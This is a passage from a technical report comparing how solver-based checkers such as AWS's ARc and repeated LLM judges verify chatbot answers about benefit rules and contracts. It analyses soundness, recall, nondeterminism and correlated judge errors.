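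In one example, Ann's husband has died, and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expense Payment. As his partner, she meets the rule about the applicant's relationship to the deceased. The answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK. The workers also recorded a "no", which applies if another close relative of the deceased is in work.

Early models did badly on these questions. The best system Sun and colleagues tried got 64.9% of the yes-or-no questions right, when always answering "yes" would have scored 62.2%. *Chain of Condition* (Lin, Lai and Feng, 2024) improved on this by separating the reading from the logic. GPT-3.5 listed the conditions, noted whether "and" or "or" connected them, and decided whether the user met each one. A short Python program then worked out which conditions were still missing. When GPT-3.5 did this last step itself, the combined score for answers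 and conditions fell from 52.9 to 36.7 out of 100, though the score for the answers alone didn't change. This was a good reason to expect a solver to help, at least with a model as weak as GPT-3.5.

Bayless and colleagues turned part of this dataset into a test for checkers, ConditionalQA-logic. The 2025 version has 349 valid items, which are the original answers with their conditions, and 173 that a checker should reject. Fourteen of the 173 are questions that the original workers had marked as unanswerable. The researchers made the other 159 by altering good answers:

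- They removed the conditions from 52 answers, which makes them satisfiable. Ann's answer would become a plain "yes".
- They made 103 answers invalid by attaching the wrong conditions, for example by swapping "yes" and "no" and leaving the conditions in place.
- They merged contradictory answers into one in 4 cases, which makes the premises impossible.

Real chatbots make other mistakes, such as misreading a date or adding a rule from another country, and Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may not represent these well. They also haven't released the altered dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the test with other judges.

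The "valid" label can be wrong as well. Arranging a funeral in the UK isn't enough to justify Ann's "yes", because a relative in work could still rule out the payment. If her "yes" is labelled valid, a strict checker is right to reject it, but the results record a false rejection. Some of ARc's many false rejections may be like this, but someone would have to check them by hand to find out how many.

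### The 2025 results

The judge in this version was Claude Sonnet 3.7. These are the main results, with the unanimous judge also tested on the rules that ARc had extracted:

| Checker | Unsupported answers accepted (of 519) | Supported answers accepted (of 1,047) | Soundness rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 13 | 163 | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 21 | 213 | 98.7% | 20.3% |
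| ARc, one translation | 22 | 332 | 98.6% | 31.7% |
| Judge, unanimous, rules instead of document | 18 | 259 | 98.9% | 24.7% |
| Judge, unanimous | 26 | 304 | 98.3% | 29.0% |
| Judge, majority | 58 | 525 | 96.3% | 50.1% |
| Judge, one call | 81 | 560 | 94.8% | 53.5% |

Bayless and colleagues set a target of 99%, and only ARc with three agreeing translations reached it. In that setting, ARc rejected more than five out of six good answers.

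The decisions add up to 1,566, three times the 522 items, and the 2026 version confirms that the researchers ran every item three times because the models' output varies. The test therefore has only 173 separate unsupported answers. Neither version reports how much the three runs differed. ARc's 13 false approvals could come from as few as five of those answers, and the unanimous judge's 26 from as few as nine. If ARc had accepted one more unsupported answer in each run, its soundness rate would have been 98.98%, below the target.

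### Better judgement or more rejections

Any checker can raise its soundness rate by rejecting more answers, even at random. Discarding half of the unanimous judge's approvals at random would leave, on average, 13 false approvals and 152 correct ones. This is almost the same result as ARc's strictest setting, which gave 13 false approvals and 163 correct ones.

Requiring three translations to agree does no better by this standard. With one translation, ARc had 22 false approvals and 332 correct ones. Discarding half of these at random would leave 11 and 166 on average, while requiring all three translations to agree left 13 and 163. These numbers are too small to show that the extra translations are useless, but they provide no evidence that disagreement between translations helps identify bad answers.

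ARc with one translation and the unanimous judge performed almost equally well at similar recall. ARc made 22 false approvals at a recall of 31.7%, and the judge made 26 at 29.0%. ARc did slightly better on both measures, but a difference of four false approvals over three passes could come from just two items.

The judge did better when it received ARc's extracted rules instead of the document. It then made fewer false approvals than ARc with two agreeing translations, 18 against 21, and accepted more of the good answers. Randomly discarding this judge's approvals until 13 false ones remained would leave about 187 correct ones, more than ARc's 163. Part of ARc's advantage may therefore come from the list of rules, and the solver may add less than one would expect. The list makes each condition explicit, and a judge can also work through it.

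When the judge had both the rules and the document, false approvals rose to 37 and recall to 34.2%. This may be because a judge with only the rules can't accept an answer based on a sentence that ARc failed to translate. A company could give a judge the rules instead of running a solver on every answer, but it would lose the solver's proofs and counterexamples.

The prompt may also have hurt the judge's performance. Most of it explains ARc's own output, and the judge must choose one of seven ARc verdicts. These include "translation ambiguous" and "too complex", although a judge doesn't translate anything and has no such limit on complexity. Any choice other than "valid" counts as a rejection. With the sentence-level FACTS prompt, the same model made 57 false approvals and accepted 52.0% of the good answers, about the same as the majority vote but with a single call. Prompts make a large difference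 to judges, as the FACTS tests also showed, so these results reflect this one prompt more than judges in general.

In the 2026 version, Bayless and colleagues defend their use of the soundness rate. Their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to lead to a wrong approval, and the soundness rate measures this. The researchers concede that it rewards abstention, so they also report recall. The soundness rate is a sensible measure for an operator that expects to pay for every wrong promise.

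A person who receives an approved answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. In the 2025 test, 7.4% of the answers approved by ARc's strictest setting were wrong, compared with 7.9% for the unanimous judge, so approvals from the two were about equally reliable. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), which discusses ARc among other uses of verification, calls the sacrifice of recall a significant pitfall. AWS replies that a rejected answer can still go to a member of staff or back to the chatbot for revision.

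### A newer judge

For the 2026 version, Bayless and colleagues enlarged the test to 563 items, 377 of them valid, and replaced the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also added LINC, an older system that translates each problem into logic and takes a majority vote over the solver's results.

| Checker | Unsupported answers accepted (of 558) | Supported answers accepted (of 1,131) | Soundness rate | Recall |
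|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 6.6% |
| ARc, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Judge, unanimous | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| Judge, one call | 35 | 400 | 97.9% | 35.4% |
| Judge, one call with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 55.0% |

ARc's strictest setting looks better here. Randomly discarding two thirds of the unanimous judge's approvals would cut its false approvals to 10, but would leave only about 122 correct ones, compared with ARc's 169. The three translations also do better than random rejection this time, with 10 false approvals instead of about 14. With one translation, ARc and the unanimous judge are close again, but now the judge has the higher recall. They changed places between the versions, as one would expect if they are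 about equally good.

Results for the single judge call changed the most. Sonnet 3.7 wrongly accepted 15.6% of the unsupported answers, and Sonnet 4.5 accepted 6.3%. Sonnet 4.5 also accepted fewer of the good answers, with recall falling from 53.5% to 35.4%, though the two sets of items differ somewhat. Requiring three votes cut Sonnet 3.7's false approvals by two thirds but cut Sonnet 4.5's only from 35 to 30, probably because Sonnet 4.5 tends to repeat the same mistakes.

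Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, did little to help Sonnet 3.7. With Sonnet 4.5, it raised the number of good answers accepted from 400 to 622. False approvals also rose, from 35 to 49, but the share of approvals that were wrong fell slightly, from 8.0% to 7.3%. That share was 5.6% for ARc's strictest setting.

A third of the test answers are bad, but most chatbots in use presumably do better. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 answers are bad and that the error rates stay the same. ARc's strictest setting would then approve about 142 good answers and 1 bad one, and leave 857 for people to review. The judge with extended thinking would approve about 522 good answers and 4 bad ones, and leave 473. ARc would prevent three or four wrong approvals but require about 380 more reviews. An insurer might well accept the extra reviews, but a library answering questions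 about late fees would not.

With so few bad answers, the judge with extended thinking would also meet the 99% target. It would still do so if up to about 11% of the chatbot's answers were bad.

Using a solver doesn't alone keep false approvals low. Proof of Thought, a solver-based system, accepted 189 of the unsupported answers, about a third. LINC, which also uses a solver, made only one false approval, but it gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions and approved very little of the rest. ARc's figure is low largely because it readily refuses to approve an answer when it can't settle on a translation or a proof.

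Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and neither version of the paper tests a judge from 2026. The 2026 version still uses the Sonnet 3.7 figures for the experiment that gave the judge ARc's rules, so it doesn't show whether a stronger judge would benefit from the rules. Bayless and colleagues point out that better models should improve ARc too, since it uses language models for translation, but ARc's recall didn't rise between the two versions.

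### Where a solver helps most

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) provides more recent evidence on which rules suit a solver, from the related task of answering questions from scratch. Claude Opus 4.7 translated four sets of rules into logic once. Smaller open-weight models then picked out the facts of each case without seeing the rules, and a solver worked out the answer. For comparison, the same small models answered directly from the full rules. The ranges in the table cover four models, from Granite-4.1 8B to GPT-OSS-120B.

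| Rules | Correct when the model answers directly | Correct with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets and baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| NBA player transactions | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

Rewording also lowered scores less with the solver. When Nair and colleagues rephrased the airline questions, for instance by adding distractions or a frustrated tone, GPT-OSS's score fell from 38% to 27% when it answered directly and from 100% to 98% with the solver.

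The comparison favors the solver because a much stronger model wrote its rules. The direct answers were also very short, averaging about 60 tokens for the airline questions, which left little room to add up fees step by step. A current reasoning model would do far better. The results are more informative about how the sets of rules differ.

Baggage fees depend on weights, routes and prices, which a language model can copy from the question, and the solver does the arithmetic. A rule against working under the influence of drugs involves no arithmetic. The hard part is deciding whether a described situation falls under the rule, and the language model has to do that with or without a solver. Benefit rules contain both kinds of condition. Whether Ann is arranging a funeral in the UK is a plain fact, but the same page lets a "close friend" of the deceased apply, and a solver has to use the language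 model's judgement of who counts as one.

The tax results illustrate the risk of translating the rules only once. All four models scored 31% with the solver, although Granite is far smaller than the others and did much worse on airline fees. The scores most likely match because the models shared a flawed translation of the tax rules. Nair and colleagues mention known gaps in some of their translations. Such a gap affects every question that depends on the missing rule, however well the model reads the question.

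The airline rules are also ambiguous. They don't specify which of a passenger's bags is free, and in 94 of 300 cases the solver found more than one possible total. The researchers instructed it to choose the lowest. The same instruction would settle the park example, where the visitor in effect asks for the lowest possible price.

An answer correctly proved from correct rules can still leave the reader with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people regularly infer more from a statement than it logically implies. The parking permit, for example, requires six months in the building and no unpaid rent. The answer "You get a permit if you have lived here for ten years and owe no rent" follows from that rule, so a solver would accept it, but a tenant of two years who reads it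 will probably conclude that there is no point in applying. Chan and colleagues suggest using LLMs to look for such misleading answers among those the solver has accepted, since LLMs tend to draw the same unwarranted inferences as people.

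## Running the same judge again

In the government-rules test, the AWS researchers tried to make the judge safer by calling it three times and accepting an answer only if all three calls approved it. Repeating a call is the easiest fix because nobody has to write rules or label answers first. But it can only catch mistakes that the judge doesn't make every time. How much it helps depends on how many of the judge's errors vary between runs and on why its verdicts vary.

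### Why identical inputs get different verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. If a judge gives "supported" a probability of 70% and "unsupported" 30%, then at a temperature of 1 it accepts the answer in about seven runs out of ten, and at zero it accepts the answer every time. When a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the software makes many such draws along the way, so one run may discuss an exception that another never mentions.

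Even at temperature zero, a judge is often not fully repeatable, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends up with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Such differences are tiny inside a language model, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

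Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) is the main source on what changes the order of addition. The lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time, so the chip itself isn't random. But a provider processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size varies with the server's load and affects how the software splits up its sums, so a judge's verdict can change with how many other requests the server is handling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the lab's argument this way: the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but a user's request may land in a different batch each time.

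Model design and caching can add to this variation. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of sub-network can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Vosti* (2026) notes that the result can also depend on whether the server cached its earlier work on a text or had to recompute it.

Engineers can remove most of this variation with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, offer such a mode, but that it slows the server and is largely confined to debugging and verification. A company that runs an open-weight judge on its own machines could accept the delay, but one that buys verdicts from a provider can use the mode only if the provider offers it.

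It is hard to say how much server effects matter for judges in practice. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) repeatedly asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers. However, the order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, so a judge that always prefers the first answer would pick each one about half the time, even at temperature 0. The remaining variation is therefore better read as an upper limit on the servers' contribution.

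A provider can also replace the model itself. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools and uses LLM judges to monitor them. After a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the judge had changed and not the products. Most upgrades probably have smaller effects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges of preference and found no significant change in accuracy between one release and the next. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled answers at regular intervals can reveal changes that happen too late for five runs on the same afternoon to detect.

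### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two judges check the same 100 unsupported answers. The first makes systematic errors, wrongly accepting the same 10 answers on every run. The second makes random errors. It always rejects 50 of the answers and accepts each of the other 50 with a probability of 20% on each run, so it also wrongly accepts 10 per run on average. A single run isn't enough to tell the judges apart. But if the checker runs the judge three times and requires approval every time, the first judge still lets 10 bad answers through, while the second lets through 50 × 0.2³ = 0.4 on average.

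Voting doesn't remove every random error, because it makes the verdict the judge gives most often more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge accepts a particular bad answer in 70% of its runs, a majority of three runs accepts it 78% of the time.

The usual argument for voting assumes that each vote has the same chance p of being right, whatever the other votes were. A majority of three is then right with probability

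p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three votes are correct, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For a judge that is right 85% of the time, they add up to 0.614 + 0.325, or 93.9%.

Real judges find some answers easier than others, so their votes on any one answer tend to be right or wrong together. Yang and colleagues model this by giving each answer its own chance q that a vote on it will be right. They draw q from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with

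α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between its errors. At ρ = 0, every answer is equally hard and the votes are independent. At ρ = 1, the judge is always right about some answers and always wrong about the rest. The number of correct votes then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and for three votes the accuracy of the majority works out as

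p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

The last factor is the share of the ideal gain that survives the correlation. At ρ = 0.5 it is only one sixth.

| Correlation between errors | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

With a correlation of 0.5, this judge can't exceed about 88% accuracy however often it votes, because it tends to give the wrong verdict on about 12% of the answers.

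On the government-rules data, the independent formula greatly underestimates how often repeated calls all approve an unsupported answer. One call to Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly approved 15.6% of the unsupported answers. If the errors were independent, three calls in a row would approve 0.156³, or 0.4%, of them. Bayless and colleagues observed 5.0%, about thirteen times as many. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of roughly 0.4 gives that rate. But the correlation also reduced the loss of recall. Three independent calls would have cut recall from 53.5% to about 15%, and it fell only to 29%.

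Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 6.3% of single calls. If its errors were independent, three calls would all be wrong 0.02% of the time. The observed rate was 5.4%, which implies a correlation of about 0.9. Both correlations are rough because they depend on a few dozen errors, but they fit the earlier sign that Sonnet 4.5 tends to repeat its mistakes.

### How stable judges are

LLM judges seem to contradict themselves less often when judging groundedness than when judging preference. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompt and settings. One of their tests, SummaC, measures groundedness: the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. Another, MT-Bench, measures preference: the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale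 as kappa.

| Judge | Agreement between runs, groundedness (SummaC) | Agreement between runs, preference (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most stable of the three, gave the same preference in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations. Human judges don't agree much about these conversations either (alpha of 0.48), so some of the instability probably comes from questions with no clear answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models grade summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly consistent about whether a summary matched the facts, but all three models were very inconsistent about its fluency.

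This is a reason for caution in applying results from preference tasks to policy questions. Yagubyan's study is one of the most thorough, with 50 runs per question for each judge, but all 29 questions are about preference, and the two answers to each were deliberately close in quality. Its main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (runs that gave the most common verdict / all runs)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were 4% and 6%. Most questions were stable, but about a quarter had flip rates above 20%. On one reasoning question, where the judge could also call a tie, the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs.

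Yagubyan also worked out how many votes it takes to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. For the half of the questions with the highest flip rates, it took 15 votes to reach 90%. These numbers are useful to anyone who wants a reproducible ranking, but they don't measure how often the judge is right. Yagubyan calls departures from the 50-run verdict "incorrect", although nobody labelled the answers, and a judge that consistently preferred the wrong answer would match its own 50-run verdict with a single vote.

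The majority verdict from repeated runs also depends on choices that stay the same in every run, such as the wording of the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict over 20 runs changed in 5 of 20 cases.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can be almost perfectly stable and still be poor. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the quality of 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters. LLaMA also scored answers 23 points too high on average, an error that averaging more runs would not remove. The study tested quality scoring rather than groundedness, and both the judges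 and the tiny GPT-2 model that wrote the answers are far behind current systems, but the warning still applies to any team that tests its judge by running it twice.

### What voting gains

The best results for voting on a groundedness task come from Haldar and Hockenmaier. They compared the balanced accuracy of single runs on SummaC with that of the majority of three, measured against human labels. The last column applies the formula for independent votes to the single-run figure. It is a rough guide because balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on two classes.

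| Judge | One run | Majority of three | If votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Voting improved all three judges by one to three points. Llama, the least consistent judge, got about half of the gain that independent votes would bring, and Qwen3, the most consistent, got about an eighth. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned sampling off, so that each model always gave the same verdict, and concluded that this hurts accuracy. The evidence for that is thin, because accuracy fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no more than it usually varies from one run to the next.

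Yang and colleagues tested the correlation formula on two sets of preference judgments. They had each judge vote several times at a temperature of 0.7, then compared the majority's accuracy with the predictions of this formula and of one that assumes independent votes. The formula assuming independence was typically off by 8 points on one set and 9 on the other. The correlation formula was typically off by less than 1 point on both sets, and never by more than 2. The correlations were high, between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges on the harder set and around 0.7 for MiniMax. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

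This strongly supports the beta-binomial model as a description of the votes, but less strongly as a way to predict them, because Yang and colleagues estimated each correlation from the same votes whose outcome they then predicted. To predict outcomes for new answers, a developer would first have to run the judge several times on a sample and assume that the new answers behave the same way.

The most relevant study for policy documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses current models and real contracts. Its groundedness task asked four models whether a confidentiality agreement supported, contradicted or didn't mention a given statement. For 30 contracts, each model ruled on one statement twelve times, with the same request each time. The researchers averaged over every possible set of three votes from the twelve, so the result doesn't depend on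 which three were chosen.

| Judge | Same verdict all 12 times (of 30) | Of these, wrong | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 5 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 5 | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Jev 1.13 | 29 | 5 | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 2 | 81.7% | 81.8% |

Jev is a cheap model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Gemini gave the same verdict every time, so voting couldn't change its results. Terra's verdicts varied more, but voting introduced almost as many errors (1.95%) as it fixed (2.04%). None of the differences is distinguishable from zero, and three votes cost three times as much as one.

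Thirty contracts are too few to rule out a small benefit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore added one statement from each of the other 93 contracts in the test set and varied the form of the request. They asked for a verdict on a statement shown alone, on one of 17 statements shown together, or on all 17. Voting across three different forms changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points, again with no clear benefit. Jev gave the same wrong verdict all twelve times on 17 of the 93 statements, Gemini on 11, Terra on 8 and Sonnet on 6. Some of the human labels for these statements may be mistaken, as they were in other benchmarks, but that wouldn't make voting more useful.

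Agreement among a judge's own calls is weak evidence that the verdict is right. When all twelve calls agreed, Sonnet was correct 92% of the time and Jev 80%. Jev's calls agreed more often than any other judge's, but its accuracy when they agreed was the lowest.

Some of Sonnet's apparently systematic errors depended on how the researchers laid out the question. On the original 30 contracts, it repeated five wrong verdicts when the request stayed the same, but only one when the form of the request varied. The number of statements on which its verdicts were inconsistent rose from one to seven. Voting across the varied requests gained only 0.6 points, so varying the request is more useful for finding doubtful answers to send to a person than for settling them automatically.

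A second model can also disagree with the first on a case where the first gives the same answer every time. One contract says that the recipient may use the information only as the agreement allows. The judges had to check the statement that the agreement grants the recipient no right to the information. The human label is "not mentioned", because a limit on use doesn't settle who has rights. Jev answered "contradiction" all twelve times, while Gemini and Sonnet answered "not mentioned" all twelve times. But different models don't make independent errors either. When Yang and colleagues combined judges from different families under one prompt, the majority vote still did worse than it would have if the votes had been independent.

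### The panels at MagicSchool

The gain at MagicSchool was much larger than these. Its staff ran 21 LLM judges, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandled student safety, excessive praise or an incomplete answer. Only one of the 21 checks whether claims are grounded. Over six months the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures, and a second judge confirmed 6% of these. Most of the flags that reached the company's analysts were false rejections.

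Rohlfs and colleagues ran the same model up to five times on each answer and flagged the answer only if it failed every time. They also chose a separate judge model for each type of failure and rewrote the instructions to count only clear and serious failures. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that pointed to a real failure rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

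The panels probably account for little of this. In an early trial with three of the judges, Rohlfs and colleagues changed only the number of calls, from one to three, and flags fell by about 40%. Applied to all 4,002 flags, a cut of that size would leave about 2,400. Even if all 24 real failures were still among them, precision would be only 1%. Five of the 21 judges ended up with a single call, and one of these, which checks reading level, still went from flagging 11% of the cases to none. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions were the main cause, though they didn't test each change separately.

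The trial also fits the other evidence that errors are correlated. If the errors had been independent, all three runs would very rarely have made the same one, and nearly all the false flags would have disappeared. Instead, about 60% of the flags came back on all three runs.

Making judges more precise can also make them miss real failures, and MagicSchool's test only partly measures this. The team wrote 570 cases with unmistakable failures to check that the judges still caught serious problems, and the final versions caught all of them. But an answer about a policy can be wrong because it omits one exception, and these cases didn't test for errors that subtle. The groundedness judge's new instructions are to consider the response as a whole, so that no single checklist item can fail it. That is close to the lenient reading that leads people to accept a summary with one bad sentence. This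 judge flagged about 4% of the test cases before the changes and none afterwards. Most of the earlier flags must have been false, since the audit found only 24 real failures across all 21 judges, but the result is little evidence of how well the judge catches subtle errors. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases that it used to report the improvement.

MagicSchool rejects an answer only if every call fails it. This reduces false rejections but lets through more bad answers than AWS's rule, which accepts an answer only if every call approves it. On the government-rules data, Sonnet 3.7's published counts for single, majority and unanimous votes imply that about 30% of the unsupported answers got at least one approval in three calls. MagicSchool's rule would have let through all of that 30%, while AWS's rule let through 5% of the unsupported answers. Rohlfs and colleagues say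 that their rule would be wrong for a system that blocks messages in real time. It suits their purpose because analysts read the flags later to decide which products to change.

The two rules also differ in cost. MagicSchool's panel stops as soon as one call passes the answer, and since most answers pass, the average cost stays close to that of one call. A panel that requires unanimous approval can stop at the first rejection, but it has to make every call for each answer it approves, so if the chatbot is usually right, the average cost can come close to that of making every call for every answer.

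### What to report about repeated runs

A single accuracy figure omits most of what a reader needs to predict whether running the same judge again will help. The earlier example of two imaginary judges and their 100 unsupported answers shows which figures distinguish the two judges.

| | Steady judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals per run | 10 | 10 on average |
| Spread between runs (standard deviation) | 0 | 2.8 |
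| Average flip rate | 0% | 10% |
| False approvals repeated in three runs | 10 | 0.4 on average |

Judged by spread and flip rate alone, the steady judge looks better. The last row reverses that ranking when three calls per answer are possible, but filling it in requires labelled answers. A useful report therefore gives the number of runs, the spread of each error rate between them, the flip rate, and the false approvals and false rejections against human labels, including how many recur in every run. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation ρ along with the number of votes. The flip rate is best shown for each answer or as a distribution, because an average of 14% can come from mostly stable answers and a few whose verdicts are close to random. The report should also include the model version, temperature, prompt and dates, since a change in any of them can change the judge.

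Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of labelled answers. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, give the standard formula for the number of test items:

n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

Here m is the expected rate, ε is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a false approval rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a team needs about 456 unsupported answers. If only one in twenty of a chatbot's answers is unsupported, people would have to label about 9,000 answers to find that many, so researchers often write or alter bad answers themselves.

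The formula for the margin of error counts separate answers, and judging the same answers again narrows the margin much less than judging new ones. If the 519 decisions on unsupported answers in the 2025 government-rules test were independent, a false approval rate of 5% would have a margin of error of 1.9 points. If the judge makes the same decision each time it sees an answer, only the 173 separate answers count, and the margin is 3.2 points. For a judge like Sonnet 4.5, the true margin is likely to be close to 3.2 points.

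## Contracts: which way judges and solvers err

Some of a judge's errors recur on every run, so it matters which way they go. *Know Your Limits*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests this by giving the same contract clauses to the same five models in four set-ups, from plain judging to a full translation with a solver. The models chose among three labels, so the results also show which labels they confuse.

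The clauses come from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a dataset built from 607 non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information confidential. Annotators decided whether each agreement entails, contradicts or doesn't mention each of the same 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same dataset in their study of voting.

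### Two standards of entailment

Researchers who study everyday language usually count a statement as entailed if most readers would infer it from the text. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy". Formal entailment is much stricter, because the conclusion has to hold whatever the non-logical words mean. For example, "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", but "Tom is a bachelor" formally entails "Tom is unmarried" only with the added premise that bachelors are unmarried.

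*Know Your Limits* relabelled part of the contract data by the formal standard. Its labels "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral" correspond to the AWS verdicts valid, invalid and satisfiable. "Neutral" covers both clauses about a different subject and clauses that almost support the statement but lack a step.

In one example, a clause lets the recipient use confidential information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement to be checked is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose not stated in the agreement. The label is neutral because the two sides might have settled the purpose in an email, though many readers would accept the statement.

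The relabelling moved 71 items from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral, and only 20 items changed in any other way. Some of the 71 may have changed because the models and annotators had less text, rather than because the logic was stricter. The original annotators worked with whole contracts, while the new study's examples are single clauses, and the researchers leave whole-document reasoning to future work. If another page of the agreement states the purpose, the statement above follows even by strict logic.

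Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81.0% of the labels (kappa 0.627), and a logician settled the rest. The annotators disagreed mostly about whether an item was entailed or neutral. A judge that misses some of these labels is therefore making mistakes that trained people also make.

The researchers also wrote new statements that supply the missing assumption or avoid the need for it. One clause covers all information disclosed, in whatever way or form. By their labels, the clause entails that confidential information may include "recorded information", because it mentions recording, but not "verbally conveyed information", because it doesn't state that speech is a form of disclosure.

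The published sample sizes don't match. According to the text, the researchers relabelled 400 items, but the label totals (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral) add up to 500, and the final set has 610 items. They most likely relabelled 500 and added 110 new statements. The new statements are all entailed or contradicted, so 295 items would still be neutral. That is 48% of 610, which matches the published score for a checker that always answers "neutral". The calculations below assume 610 items.

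### Four ways to check a clause

The plain judge received the annotators' guideline as its prompt, which required it to rely only on the clause and not to assume legal knowledge or common business practices. The structured judge received the prompt for translating the text into logic but returned a label directly.

In the third set-up, a model translated the clause and statement into first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some", and then had to give the verdict a solver would reach. In the fourth, Z3, a widely used SMT solver, worked out the verdict from the translation. The table shows the share of correct labels.

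| Model | Plain judge | Structured judge | Model judges the translation | Translation and Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

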